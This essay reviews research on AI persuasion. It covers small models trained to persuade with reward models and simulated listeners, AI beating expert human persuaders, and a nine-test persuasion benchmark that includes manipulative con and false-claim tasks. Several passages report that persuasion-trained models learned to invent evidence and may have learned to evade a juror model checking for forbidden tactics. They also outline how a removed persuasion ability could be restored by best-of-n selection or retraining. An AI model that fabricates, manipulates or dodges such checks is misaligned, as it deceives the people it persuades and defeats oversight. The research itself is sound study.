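In the message experiment, Qwen1.5-7B was already about as persuasive as the largest models, which suggests that a model of that size can write a coherent argument for the right side. In conversations, though, persuasiveness kept rising with model size, from 5.4 points for Qwen1.5-7B to 8.7 for Llama 3 405B. Basic coherence probably does not explain all of that increase.

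The rest of the gain need not come from a special talent for persuasion, because a conversation is a harder task than a short message. A model has to understand an objection, answer it, remember what it said earlier and keep to its side over several turns. It also needs relevant facts, and the study found that models tended to be more persuasive when they made more factual claims. These are all part of general language competence. A task-completion score for conversations would have to measure these things too, and might then explain much more of the gain than a score for grammar, topic and side.

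Greater size probably first gives a model the ability to do the task at all, then brings a smaller gain that may also come from general competence. Neither experiment found a benefit from size that was clearly specific to persuasion. This fits the idea that persuasion comes from the same abilities as explaining and reasoning, but neither experiment separately tested how well the models explain or reason.

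The two versions of GPT-4o show that persuasiveness can change a lot while size stays the same. This change would be evidence that persuasiveness is separable from general language competence only if the newer version were no better at other language tasks, which the study did not test.

In discussing the message experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues considered whether the developers of GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus had deliberately made these models less persuasive. They thought this unlikely, because persuasion is so close to creative writing and argumentation that weakening it could easily make a model worse in general. They expected developers to train models to refuse sensitive requests instead. Their view of how weakening persuasion would affect a model is an informed guess, since neither experiment tested it.

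## Small models trained to persuade

The two versions of GPT-4o suggest that post-training can make a model more persuasive without making it larger. Hackenburg and colleagues compared the two directly and found the newer one 3.50 points more persuasive, though it may also have been better at language in general. Experiments that train a model specifically to persuade are easier to interpret. Several teams have run them on models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, often small enough to run on a laptop.

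### Choosing the best of twelve replies

The main case is Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters. Hackenburg and colleagues first trained it on ordinary conversations, with no emphasis on persuasion. They then added a reward model, in four steps:

1. They collected 56,283 conversations in which GPT-4o tried to persuade people, along with each person's agreement before and after.
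2. They used these conversations to fine-tune a copy of GPT-4o, so that it could read a conversation and predict how far the person's view would move.
3. In new conversations, Llama wrote at least 12 candidate replies at every turn.
4. The reward model scored the candidates, and the participant saw only the one with the highest score.

In a conversation of average length, seven turns, Llama would write at least 84 replies and the participant would read seven of them.

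With this help, Llama's persuasive effect rose from about 6 points to about 9, matching the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which took an estimated 50 times as much computation to train. The researchers did the same with a Llama model of 405 billion parameters. Across the two models, the reward model raised the persuasive effect by an average of 2.32 points from a baseline of 7.3. Based on the study's trend for open models, a gain of that size would otherwise take nearly 20 times as much training computation.

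A simple calculation shows why choosing among replies helps. Suppose the replies a model might write at some point in a conversation differ in persuasiveness, following a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Suppose also that the reward model's scores have a correlation of *r* with the replies' true persuasiveness. The chosen reply will then be better than an average one by about

1.63 × *r* × σ

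if there are 12 candidates, and by 1.87 × *r* × σ if there are 20. More candidates add little, but the spread σ matters a great deal, because choosing among near-identical replies gains nothing. This may be why the reward model helped commercial models so much less, adding only 0.63 points to an average effect of 9.8. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models' replies vary less.

### A small writer with a large editor

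The reward model only picked from replies that Llama could already write, and did not change Llama's parameters. The small model must therefore have been able to write some strong replies but lacked a reliable way to identify them. The judgement about which reply would work came from GPT-4o, a far larger model.

When the researchers fine-tuned the Llama models themselves on 9,270 highly persuasive conversations, the models became more accurate but not clearly more persuasive. This qualifies Hackenburg's claim in the University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025) that very small models "can be fine-tuned" to match massive proprietary ones.

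The weak result may partly reflect conversations that ended in a large change of view because the person was easy to persuade. A model that imitates these conversations copies a lot of text that did not cause the change. The reward model also learned from unsuccessful conversations, so it had a better chance of distinguishing replies that persuaded people from those that happened to precede a change of view.

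The reliance on GPT-4o also affects who could repeat the method, because Hackenburg and colleagues trained their reward model through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and OpenAI can reject jobs. It rejected one when El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tried to train a smaller OpenAI model on election messages. An open model might serve as the reward model instead, but Hackenburg and colleagues did not test one.

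### Training on persuasive text

In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) had more success with imitation. They trained another 8-billion-parameter Llama model in three stages, starting with a version that had already lost most of its tendency to refuse requests. It still declined to write persuasively, so they first trained it on web pages promoting conspiracy theories until it complied. They then fine-tuned it on claims paired with persuasive arguments. Finally, they used preference optimization, showing the model two arguments for the same claim and training it to favour the one that had changed people's minds more.

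The researchers randomly assigned 835 US adults to read texts from one of these stages, from GPT-4 or from a neutral source. Each person read about ten political issues, and the models tailored their texts to the reader's profile. The table shows the average change in agreement on the study's own rating scale.

| Source of the texts | Average change |
|---|---|
| Neutral text | 0.056 |
| Llama after conspiracy training | 0.103 |
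| Llama after further training on persuasive text | 0.178 |
| Llama after further preference optimization | 0.185 |
| GPT-4 | 0.055 |

Dalmiere and colleagues report differences as Cohen's *d*, which divides the gap between two averages by the typical spread of individual results. Training on persuasive text had a small to moderate effect, *d* = (0.178 − 0.103) / 0.254 = 0.30. Preference optimization added almost nothing (*d* = 0.03), though the study was not designed to show that it has no effect. The preference pairs came from the same dataset as the persuasive texts, so there may have been little left to learn from them.

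Surprisingly, GPT-4 did no better than neutral text, whereas a 200-word message from GPT-4o moved readers by about 6 points in Hackenburg and colleagues' study. In a follow-up analysis, Dalmiere and colleagues also estimated that GPT-4 scored 0.127 higher than neutral text for readers with typical initial attitudes, which is hard to reconcile with the nearly equal averages in the table. The researchers did not preregister their plan, the data violated several assumptions of their main statistical test, and they measured attitudes only immediately after reading.

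Even if the gain from persuasive text is real, it may not be a gain in persuasive skill alone. Conspiracy training had taught the model to turn a title into a web page. The next stage taught it to argue for a given claim, which was the task in the experiment. Some of the improvement could therefore come from doing the task properly, as it did among the small models in the single-message experiment. The persuasive text may also have partly repaired damage from the conspiracy training, a possibility Dalmiere and colleagues left open by not testing the model before that stage. This could also explain why imitation helped here but not in Hackenburg and colleagues' study, where the starting model had trained on 100,000 ordinary conversations.

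### Practising on simulated listeners

In reinforcement learning, a model tries many replies, and training makes the ones that earn a reward more likely. This takes far more conversations than researchers can easily run with people, so they usually have another language model play the person being persuaded.

In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, Cheng and You (2025) trained a Llama model with 3 billion parameters on about 2,700 debate claims. They rewarded it according to how far a simulated listener moved towards the claim on a seven-point scale, from "strongly oppose" to "strongly support". Training raised the average shift over three rounds of argument from 0.21 to 0.38. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters achieved 0.44 without this training, so the small model nearly matched one more than 20 times its size. It was still far behind DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning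 model, which achieved 1.27.

The gain partly carried over to listeners not used in training. For example, the shift in a Mistral model rose from 1.34 to as much as 1.67. But the size of the shift also depended heavily on the listener. Before any training, the small persuader moved the Mistral model six times as far as it moved the Llama listener.

*Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) finds only slight agreement between models' judgements of whether an argument would change someone's mind and whether it actually changed people's minds. The models gave more weight than people did to signs of credibility and overlap in topic, and less to novelty and emotional engagement. A model that practises on simulated listeners may therefore learn some habits that do not work on people.

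Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) obtained much larger gains in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*. They turned 1,221 historical trials from London's Old Bailey into a game in which a small model plays the prosecutor. The prosecutor receives a fixed list of evidence and has three turns to convince a juror, played by a larger model. In the harder version, the juror starts with a 10% probability of convicting. Before training, a prosecutor with 4 billion parameters raised this probability by 49 percentage points, and one with 8 billion raised it by 37. After 100 training steps, both raised it by 86 points, out of a possible 90.

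### Invented evidence

Much of this success came with fabrication. The prosecutors invented about one claim per trial before training and more than six afterwards. They also made up more claims when Wei and colleagues had them sell a house or give nutrition advice, tasks they had never trained on.

To see which tactics the reward favoured, the researchers analysed 8,800 games that the original models had played under various instructions. The tactics most strongly associated with success included misrepresenting evidence, inventing it and pressing the juror to change its belief. Logical argument was also associated with success. The reward counted only the change in the juror's belief, so honest and deceptive tactics that changed it equally were rewarded equally.

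Fabrication may work better on a simulated juror than on people. In one condition, Hackenburg and colleagues told the largest Llama model to use fabricated information. Its share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.51 percentage points compared with the ordinary instruction to use facts and evidence, but it did not become more persuasive.

Accuracy nonetheless fell in their study when persuasion rose. The drop was small with the reward model, but the newer GPT-4o's share of accurate claims was 12.53 points lower than the older version's. *How do AI models persuade?*, the UK AI Security Institute's account of the study, suggests that models making many claims may run out of reliable facts and fall back on weaker ones. That explanation only partly fits the reward model, since the replies it chose contained just 1.15 more claims per conversation. Across the study's different instructions to the models,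 each extra claim was associated with a persuasion gain of about 0.30 points, which would account for roughly 0.35 of the reward model's 2.32-point gain.

Wei and colleagues also tried to train persuasion without the dishonesty. They listed the permitted and forbidden tactics in the prosecutor's instructions and subtracted 0.3 from the reward for each forbidden tactic the prosecutor used. After 200 training steps, the two models used 57% and 55% fewer forbidden tactics, but their persuasive effect had risen by only 27% and 26%. When the models first learned to imitate honest arguments written by GPT-5.4-mini, a stronger model, their use of forbidden tactics fell by 72% and 60%, and their persuasive effect rose by 31% and 49%.

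So small models can learn to persuade better while manipulating less, but they lose much of the gain in persuasiveness. The model playing the juror also checked for forbidden tactics, so the prosecutors may have learned partly to avoid detection.

### Competing for an audience's approval

A company that trains a model to increase sales or clicks may get similar side effects without aiming for persuasion itself. El and Zou trained two 8-billion-parameter models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote two messages, and 20 simulated people chose between them. The model then learned to imitate the winner. In a variant called text feedback, it also learned to predict what the simulated people had thought of each message. El and Zou instructed the models to stay truthful throughout.

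The table shows the results of text feedback. A win rate of 50% would mean the audience liked the trained model's messages no better than the original model's.

| Task and model | Win rate against the original, % | Problem measured | Before, % of messages | After, % of messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5 | Misrepresentation | 0.91 | 1.27 |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9 | Misrepresentation | 2.28 | 2.60 |
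| Elections, Qwen | 53.0 | Disinformation | 5.70 | 7.23 |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9 | Disinformation | 5.08 | 6.41 |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5 | Disinformation | 1.66 | 4.79 |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4 | Disinformation | 7.78 | 5.53 |

The problems usually grew, but from a low level, and in one case they shrank. The increases look larger in El and Zou's summary because it gives relative changes, such as a 188.6% rise in disinformation for Qwen's social media posts. The summary also pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different training runs. In the run with the 6.3-point gain, misrepresentation rose by 5.7%.

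The side effects also depended on the audience. When El and Zou described the simulated people by age, income and education instead of by short biographies, misrepresentation and populist language still increased, by 18% and 19% on average, but election disinformation did not change on average. The gain in appeal was more robust. It also appeared with real people, who preferred the trained Llama model's sales pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%).

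### Did general ability stay the same?

These experiments can show that persuasion is separable only if training left the models' other abilities unchanged. *On the Adaptive Psychological Persuasion of Large Language Models* reports the most direct check. Its three models, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, learned from successful and failed attempts to convince another model of false facts. Their scores on MMLU, the broad test of knowledge, hardly changed. Llama's score rose from 66.23% to 66.60% and Qwen's from 71.20% to 71.21%, while Falcon's fell from 66.92% to 66.88%.

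However, the training hardly changed persuasion either, so the stable test scores are weak evidence that persuasion can be separated from general competence. Without instructions to use a particular tactic, Llama's success rate rose from 29.0% to 30.2% and Falcon's from 68.1% to 69.6%, while Qwen's fell from 44.4% to 40.8%. Larger gains appeared mainly when Llama had to use tactics that had worked badly before, such as flattery.

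Wei and colleagues did find damage to a narrower skill, checking a statement against a list of evidence. They gave their prosecutor models invented claims and asked whether each was a true fact about the case. The models accepted the same claims as true more often as persuasion training progressed. Checking evidence this way is part of general competence, and a multiple-choice test of knowledge could easily miss a decline in it.

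The damage was avoidable, though. When the researchers also trained the models to spot fabrications, they became almost perfect at it while still learning to persuade. However, they still used about as many forbidden tactics as before.

### Adding persuasion and bringing it back

Llama-3.1-8B with its reward model is close to one half of a double dissociation, a strong persuader with modest general ability. But it drew with GPT-4o, and Schmidt and Biafora's argument requires the less competent model to win outright. The combined system also contained a copy of GPT-4o, so its competence was not really that of a small model. The reinforcement learning experiments avoid this second problem because the trained model works alone, but they did not test persuasion on people.

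These teams all tried to make models more persuasive, and none tried to make a strong model less persuasive while keeping its other abilities. Their results provide little evidence about whether that can be done, because training can improve a skill even if no training could remove it without harming related skills.

The experiments are more informative about what might happen after someone tries to remove a model's persuasive ability. Choosing among candidate replies requires a way to score them, but no access to the model's parameters. If one in ten of a weakened model's replies were still persuasive, a set of 12 would include at least one 72% of the time (1 − 0.9¹²). If only one in a thousand were, the figure would be about 1%. A removal that only made persuasive replies less common could therefore be easy to get around, at least for someone with a good reward model.

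Anyone with a copy of the model could also retrain it to persuade. Dalmiere and colleagues used an existing collection of arguments, and Cheng and You needed only about 2,700 claims and a simulated listener. Retraining might be harder if removing the ability had also damaged the knowledge and reasoning that persuasion draws on, but then the model would be much less useful for explaining too. None of these studies began with a model that had lost the ability to persuade, so how hard it would be to restore is unknown.

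## AI against expert human persuaders, and why AI won

Commercial models can beat skilled human persuaders without special training in persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) compared AI with members of the public, champion debaters and professional canvassers in four preregistered experiments, which covered 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In one experiment, they also slowed the AI down to find out where its advantage came from. That test helps in judging separability because it shows whether people still felt they were learning when the AI became less persuasive.

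### The contest

The first three experiments used ten UK policy proposals, such as keeping the monarchy or raising the state pension age. Participants rated a proposal before and after chatting with a persuader for up to ten turns. They did not know whether the persuader was a person or an AI. The AI persuaders, which included versions of Claude, GPT, Grok and Gemini, were instructed to persuade by providing information.

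Hackenburg and colleagues tried to give the humans the best possible chance. They chose the "selected laypeople" from the top performers in a four-round persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants. All 56 debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters also chose the proposals, picking those they expected to argue best. The canvassers worked for a UK fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations. The best persuader in each of these groups won £1,000.

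| Persuaders | Number | Preparation | Their persuasive effect, points | AI's lead, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Selected laypeople | 87 | 3 hours of practice conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | Saw the proposals 7 days ahead | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8 hours of paid research, 1.5 hours of practice | 8.3 | 4.6 |
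| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 16 hours of paid preparation, 7 hours of practice | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Each lead has a margin of error of about 1.5 points, and no individual human reliably beat the AI. Among participants who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking with the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking with a human, depending on the group.

The coaching took two four-hour sessions. Debaters could chat with the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, and see how much each of their earlier conversations had persuaded the listener. They could also pick any point in an old conversation and see what the AI would have written there. Afterwards, they wrote 19% more words per message and made 54% more fact-checkable claims per conversation. Their persuasive effect rose by 1.0 point, too little to distinguish from chance.

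In the fourth experiment, 18 canvassers and Claude Opus 4.6 raised money for Save the Children, a charity for which the canvassers' firm had collected more than £800,000 between 2016 and 2023. Participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus. The AI increased donations over the control group by more than three times as much as the canvassers did.

In September 2026, the researchers contacted the participants again, typically about 10 months after the first two experiments and 5 months after the others. Much of the change in attitudes had faded, whether the persuader was an AI or a person, and the researchers could no longer detect an effect on donations.

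The contest also took place in a medium that suits AI. The human persuaders had to type, could not paste in prepared text, and could not start writing until their partner had replied. They were strangers to the people they were persuading. A debater speaking aloud or a longtime, trusted friend might do much better.

### What the 2025 study suggested about information

Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 conversation study had already suggested that AI persuades by supplying a lot of information. Of the eight sets of instructions it compared, the one telling models to use facts and evidence produced an effect of 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 for telling them only to be as persuasive as possible. Two techniques from research on human persuasion did worse than that basic instruction: moral reframing, which appeals to the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which begins by drawing out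 the listener's views at length.

The researchers used GPT-4o to count the fact-checkable claims in each conversation, a measure they call information density. On a sample of 198 messages, its counts correlated at 0.87 with those of two professional fact-checkers. The gain of about 0.30 points per extra claim comes from comparing eight sets of instructions. Across them, the number of claims correlated with persuasion at 0.77, but with so few sets, the 95% interval ran from 0.09 to 0.99.

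To find out how much of the variation in persuasion information could explain, Hackenburg and colleagues compared three statistical models that predicted people's final attitudes. The first used only their initial attitudes and which study they were in. The second added the number of claims expected under each experimental condition, and the third also added the attitude change expected under each condition. If *R*² is the share of variation that a statistical model accounts for, the share explained by information is

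(*R*²₂ − *R*²₁) / (*R*²₃ − *R*²₁)

This came to 44% across all conditions and 75% among models with their developers' own post-training.

These figures do not show that the claims caused the persuasion. The researchers randomly assigned the instructions, but an instruction to use evidence can also change a reply in other ways, such as making it longer or more confident. A better test would vary how much information the same AI could deliver.

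### Slowing the AI down

In the 2026 study, elite debaters wrote about 54 words per reply and took about 95 seconds, while the AI wrote 294 words and began replying in under a second. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore added a version of the AI that had to reply at about the debaters' length and speed.

Getting the length right was surprisingly fiddly, because the models followed word limits only loosely. Each day, the researchers gave each model a new target:

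target = (51 − *p* × *m*) / (1 − *p*)

Here 51 is the debaters' average message length in words, *p* is the share of the data already collected, and *m* is the model's average length so far. If a model had averaged 61 words halfway through data collection, its next target would be (51 − 0.5 × 61) / 0.5 = 41 words. The formula corrects for earlier overshooting so that the overall average ends up close to the debaters'.

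Under this cap, the AI made about 12 claims per conversation instead of about 37, and its persuasive effect fell by 4.2 points. Its lead over the coached debaters fell to an estimated 0.0 points (interval −1.7 to 1.6). Conversations with the capped AI lasted as many turns as before, so people leaving early did not cause the drop.

This is stronger evidence than the 2025 correlations because participants were randomly assigned to the capped AI. It also shows that extra claims bring diminishing returns. At 0.30 points per claim, losing 25 claims should have reduced the AI's persuasive effect by 7.5 points, but the drop was 4.2. If the whole drop came from having fewer claims, each doubling of the number of claims added about 2.6 points in this range. At that rate, the debaters' 54% increase in claims after coaching should have added about 1.6 points, which is compatible with their actual gain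 of 1.0.

However, the number of claims cannot be the whole explanation. Judging by their figures, the coached debaters made only about 4.6 claims per conversation, well under half as many as the capped AI. At 2.6 points per doubling of claims, the capped AI should have beaten them by about 3.6 points, but it only matched them. The debaters seem to have persuaded more with each claim, perhaps by choosing claims that suited the listener or raising them at better moments. When Hackenburg and colleagues statistically adjusted for the number of claims, the remaining difference between humans and AI was not significant. With the capped AI included, it favoured the humans by 1.4 points.

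Much of the AI's advantage over experts came from its ability to recall relevant facts and write them out very quickly, which also helps a model explain a tax or a vaccine. Better rhetoric probably contributed little.

### What the cap did to learning

After each conversation, participants rated their partner. The cap lowered their ratings of how strong the arguments were and how much they had learned by about 11.8 points each. Rapport ratings fell roughly half as much, by 6.8 points for feeling understood and 6.4 for enjoyment. Participants also rated the capped AI as seeming 7.5 points more human.

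This is the most direct evidence available on what explanation might lose if a model became less persuasive. The cap removed about 4 of the AI's roughly 14 points of persuasive effect, and the ratings about information fell most. If the AI had persuaded mainly through charm, slowing it down might instead have made it less likeable while leaving people feeling just as well informed. At least for political opinions, much of what persuades people seems to be what they experience as a good explanation.

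However, an explanation that seems good to people may not be good. Participants rated their own learning, and nobody tested what they knew after the conversation. Inaccurate claims may feel as instructive as accurate ones. Someone who came away with five false statistics about immigration could report having learned a great deal, so a drop in this rating could mean that participants absorbed less misinformation, less knowledge, or both.

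A longer reply is also not always a better explanation. Someone who asks who would pay a new tax may understand a 50-word answer better than a 300-word one full of figures. Participants might have rated the longer answer as more informative even if they remembered less of it. Researchers could test this with a short quiz on facts relevant to the proposal, given before and after people talk with each version of the AI.

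The cap changed the speed and length of the AI's replies together, so the results do not show which of the two mattered. Perhaps a long reply that arrived after 90 seconds would have persuaded as well as an instant one, or perhaps speed made the AI seem knowledgeable. Testing a slow AI with no word limit and a fast AI with a word limit would separate the two effects.

The cap also did not remove the model's ability to persuade. The model kept the same knowledge and skills, and lifting the cap would have restored its full effect at once. The experiment shows that one way of limiting persuasion also limited how much people felt they learned. A more selective change to the model, such as one that affected which facts it chose but not how many it gave, might have less effect on how much people feel they learn.

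### Other reasons the AI might have won

AI's advantage could have less to do with information if people respond differently to AI. Geoff Tomaino, a marketing researcher, and a co-author had participants discuss matters of opinion, such as whether morning or evening exercise is better. Participants believed they were talking with either an AI or another person, but a language model wrote all the replies. Tomaino (2026) explains in *From People to Prompts* that those who thought they were talking with an AI argued back less and were more persuaded. Many people think an AI's position is fixed, so they see little point in trying to change it.

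Stanford GSB's *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* describes a related study by Tormala and Lu. People were more receptive to messages they disagreed with when they believed an AI had written them, because they thought AI was better informed, less biased and less intent on persuading them.

Participants in the expert study did not know whether they were talking to a person or an AI, but a 300-word reply that appears almost instantly is a strong hint that it came from an AI. The cap removed that hint and made the AI seem more human, so people may have started arguing back. Some of the 4.2-point loss could have come from this rather than from missing information. Hackenburg and colleagues deliberately did not ask participants whether they thought their partner was an AI, because most took part in several conversations and the question could have affected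 the later ones.

There is evidence against this explanation too. ScienceUpFirst's *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* reports an experiment with nearly 1,000 participants in which conversations with a language model reduced belief in conspiracy theories whether people thought their partner was a human or an AI. The two results may differ because the topics differ. Someone who prefers morning exercise has little evidence to consider, so it matters more whether they bother to argue. Facts can matter more when the topic is a conspiracy theory, and policy proposals such as raising the pension age fall in between.

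People may instead respond to the number of claims without weighing them. In Richard Petty and John Cacioppo's elaboration likelihood model of persuasion, people who think hard about a message judge its arguments, while others rely on cues, such as how many arguments there are. A reply with ten statistics could then persuade someone who took in none of them, because it looked well researched.

Whether persuasive ability can be separated from general competence depends partly on why the claims persuade. If they persuade because people understand them, a model that persuades less will probably also explain less. If they work mainly as a cue, a developer might be able to make a model less persuasive without making its explanations worse, by training it to give three relevant facts instead of ten.

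The existing data do not clearly favour either account. In the 2025 study, conditions with more inaccurate claims were not more persuasive once Hackenburg and colleagues controlled for the total number of claims. This could happen if people only counted claims, but also if they considered each one carefully and could not tell which were false. The drop in ratings of argument strength under the cap is also ambiguous, because people may judge an argument to be strong because it contains many facts. A direct test would give one group several strong claims and another group the same claims plus some true but irrelevant ones.

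AI and human persuaders differ in more than the number of claims they make. UBC Science's *Can AI persuade you to go vegan—or harm yourself?* (2025) describes a smaller comparison in which GPT-4 made more arguments than human persuaders and wrote eight sentences for every two of theirs. It also gave more practical help, such as recommending specific vegan brands, and agreed with people more often. Participants found it more pleasant to talk to. The humans were better at asking questions to find out about the other person.

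### Opinions and actions

Information seems to matter less when the aim is to get people to do something. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 UK adults, in which AI models tried to persuade participants to sign real petitions on topics such as nuclear disarmament and pig welfare. To sign, participants had to enter their name and email address on a separate page.

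In the first experiment, support for the petition rose by 0.20 standard deviations with instructions to give information about the issue, compared with 0.07 with other instructions. But the information instructions didn't increase signing more than the others did. Signing rose by about 12 percentage points with the information instructions and 13 with the others.

The second experiment compared eight strategies. Giving people information about the issue was among the best at changing attitudes but the worst at getting signatures, raising signing by 16.2 points. Helping people plan when and how to act raised it by 21.2 points, and letting the model combine all the strategies raised it by 23.7.

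Self-reported learning followed the same pattern. Across the conditions of the first experiment, it correlated at 0.87 with the effect on support for the petition but at −0.15 with the effect on signing. In the second experiment, the correlations were 0.85 and −0.16. One experiment had only 15 conditions and the other only 8, so a modest link between learning and signing could have gone undetected. The eight strategies also differed fairly little in their effect on signing, which left less variation for learning to explain.

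Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the two outcomes involve different people. Attitudes changed mostly among people who did not yet support the petition, while the increase in signing came mostly from people who already supported it. Supporters may need a reason to act now more than another fact about child poverty.

Information still helped get people to act, since even the worst strategy raised signing by 16.2 points. The AI that outperformed the canvassers at fundraising was also told to give information, though about what a donation would achieve rather than the issue in general. But if getting people to act depends less on how much they learn, making a model less informative would be a poor way to stop it from mobilising them. The model might become much less able to change opinions and somewhat less useful for explaining things, but still be good at getting supporters to sign.

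## Nine persuasion tests run on the same fifteen models

The petition experiments suggest that different kinds of persuasion need different strategies, so the best model for one kind may not be the best for another. In October 2026, Dementaviciute and colleagues reported the broadest check of this so far. They ran nine published persuasion tests on the same fifteen language models and also tested each model's general competence, so their results show how closely persuasive ability follows general competence.

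The smallest model was a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, and the most capable included GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1. The fifteen models scored from 29% to 92% on MMLU-Pro, the test of knowledge and reasoning, and from 49% to 96% on IFEval, the test of following instructions. The researchers put the two scores on a common scale and averaged them to get one competence score per model.

No people took part. Where a test needed a persuadee, another model, GPT-4.1-mini, played the role.

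### Three of the tests

The researchers adapted the Subjective Opinion test from *Persuade Me if You Can* (Bozdag, Mehri and colleagues, 2025). It uses debatable claims about politics and society. The simulated persuadee rates its support for a claim from 1 to 5, exchanges seven messages with the model, and rates the claim again. The score is the change in rating divided by the largest possible change. If the rating rises from 2 to 4, the model scores 2/3, because the rating could have risen three points, to 5.

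MakeMePay is a game from OpenAI in which the model plays a con artist. The persuadee has an imaginary $100, and the model has up to ten turns to talk it into handing some over. The score is the average amount handed over across 250 games.

In False Claim, the model receives a question and a wrong answer, for example that the writer Eugen Roth worked in Paris instead of Munich. It writes a paragraph of misleading evidence, and the persuadee reads it and answers the question. The score is the share of replies that contain the wrong answer. Each model wrote 1,320 paragraphs, one for each of eleven persuasion strategies on each of 120 questions.

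### How far persuasion follows competence

The researchers compared tests by their rank correlation, which is 1 if two tests put the models in the same order, about 0 if the orders are unrelated, and −1 if one order is the reverse of the other. They excluded one test, about misleading other models in a debate, because its results were too unreliable. The table shows the rank correlation between competence and each of the other eight tests.

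| Test | What the model has to do | Type | Correlation with competence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subjective Opinion | Win support for a debatable claim | Rational | 0.90 |
| Rationale | Justify recommending one of two arguments | Rational | 0.65 |
| Reduce Meat | Persuade a simulated person to eat less meat | Rational | 0.63 |
| Rewrite Text | Make a human-written text more persuasive | Rational | 0.58 |
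| MakeMeSay | Get the persuadee to say a secret word without noticing | Manipulative | 0.58 |
| Benign Request | Talk a reluctant persuadee into something harmless | Rational | 0.50 |
| MakeMePay | Con the persuadee out of money | Manipulative | −0.04 |
| False Claim | Convince the persuadee of a falsehood | Manipulative | −0.57 |

The average correlation between pairs of tests was only 0.25. Seven models came first on at least one of the nine tests, and Claude Fable 5.1 came first on two and last on another. Random noise is unlikely to explain these differences, because the eight tests whose items the researchers split in half each gave much the same ranking from both halves. Correcting for the remaining noise raised the average correlation only to 0.29.

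Most of the agreement between tests came from weak models doing badly on all of them. Among the five most advanced models, the average correlation between tests was 0.00. This may be partly because the persuadee, GPT-4.1-mini, gives in too easily to show which of two strong persuaders is better.

The five rational tests had an average correlation of 0.56 with one another. The three manipulative tests barely correlated with one another (0.03) or with the rational tests (0.06). This is weak evidence for a divide between two kinds of persuasion, because Dementaviciute and colleagues tried eighteen ways of grouping the tests, and with that many attempts, some grouping will often look good by chance. The divide had a *p*-value of 0.036 on its own and 0.39 after correction for the other attempts. The labels are also debatable. Benign Request counts as rational because its goal is harmless, but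 its instructions offer the model fifteen manipulative strategies.

### What the tests share besides competence

If persuasion is a distinct ability, scores on different persuasion tests should correlate more strongly than they would from competence alone. If two tests have only their dependence on competence in common, the correlation between them should be roughly the product of their correlations with competence. For Subjective Opinion and Reduce Meat, that product is 0.90 × 0.63 = 0.57, and the actual correlation is 0.56. Any separate persuasive skill that these two tests both measure must have little effect on their scores.

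Across all eight tests, controlling for competence lowered the average correlation between tests from 0.25 to 0.15, but it raised the correlation for some pairs. For False Claim and Reduce Meat, the correlation rose from −0.11 to 0.39, because competence alone predicts a correlation of −0.57 × 0.63 = −0.36. Among equally competent models, those that did better on one of these two tests tended to do better on the other. This could reflect a distinct persuasive skill, or it could be chance, since there were only fifteen models.

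Several of the rational tests correlate with competence at only about 0.6, so something other than competence may also affect the scores, though not necessarily a general skill at persuasion. Scores may partly depend on how well a model suits a particular persuadee. Reduce Meat uses two simulated people, one easy to persuade and one hard, and the models that did well with one tended to do worse with the other (a correlation of −0.30).

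### Why low manipulation scores mislead

In the False Claim test, more competent models were worse at convincing the persuadee of a falsehood, but the most competent models often did not try to do so. The result is therefore weaker evidence than it appears that persuasion can be separated from competence.

In 64% of its paragraphs, GPT-5.6 Sol corrected the false claim it was supposed to support, though it almost never refused the task outright. Counting corrections and refusals together, the share of paragraphs in which a model declined ranged from 12% for EXAONE 4.0.1 (32 billion parameters) to 84% for Claude Fable 5.1. More competent models declined more often (a correlation of 0.76), and models that declined more often had lower scores (−0.81).

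When Dementaviciute and colleagues counted only the paragraphs that argued for the false claim, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 91% of the time, against a median of 63% across the models. The overall success rate hides this difference because it also counts paragraphs that corrected the claim. GPT-5.6 Sol argued as asked in about 36% of its paragraphs, so if its corrections misled nobody, its overall rate would be roughly 0.36 × 0.91, or 33%. A model that argued as asked 88% of the time and succeeded at the median rate would score roughly 0.88 × 0.63, or 55%, and would therefore seem more dangerous despite being much less convincing when it argued for the false claim.

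When only these paragraphs were counted, more competent models ranked higher on False Claim, and its average correlation with the other tests rose from −0.26 to 0.38. Most of the apparent separation between persuasive ability and general competence therefore came from differences in how willing the models were to do the task. *On the Adaptive Psychological Persuasion of Large Language Models*, the source of the test, had already linked Llama's weak persuasion to its safety mechanisms.

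The 91% may slightly overstate how persuasive GPT-5.6 Sol is, because the model in effect chose which claims to argue for. If it corrected the absurd claims and supported the plausible ones, it was arguing for positions that are easier to defend. A fairer comparison would use only questions on which every model argued as asked.

### The con-artist game

MakeMePay is harder to explain away. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-OSS-120B, which ranked third and sixth on competence, refused nearly every game and so scored close to zero. The rank correlation for *n* models is

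ρ = 1 − 6 × Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

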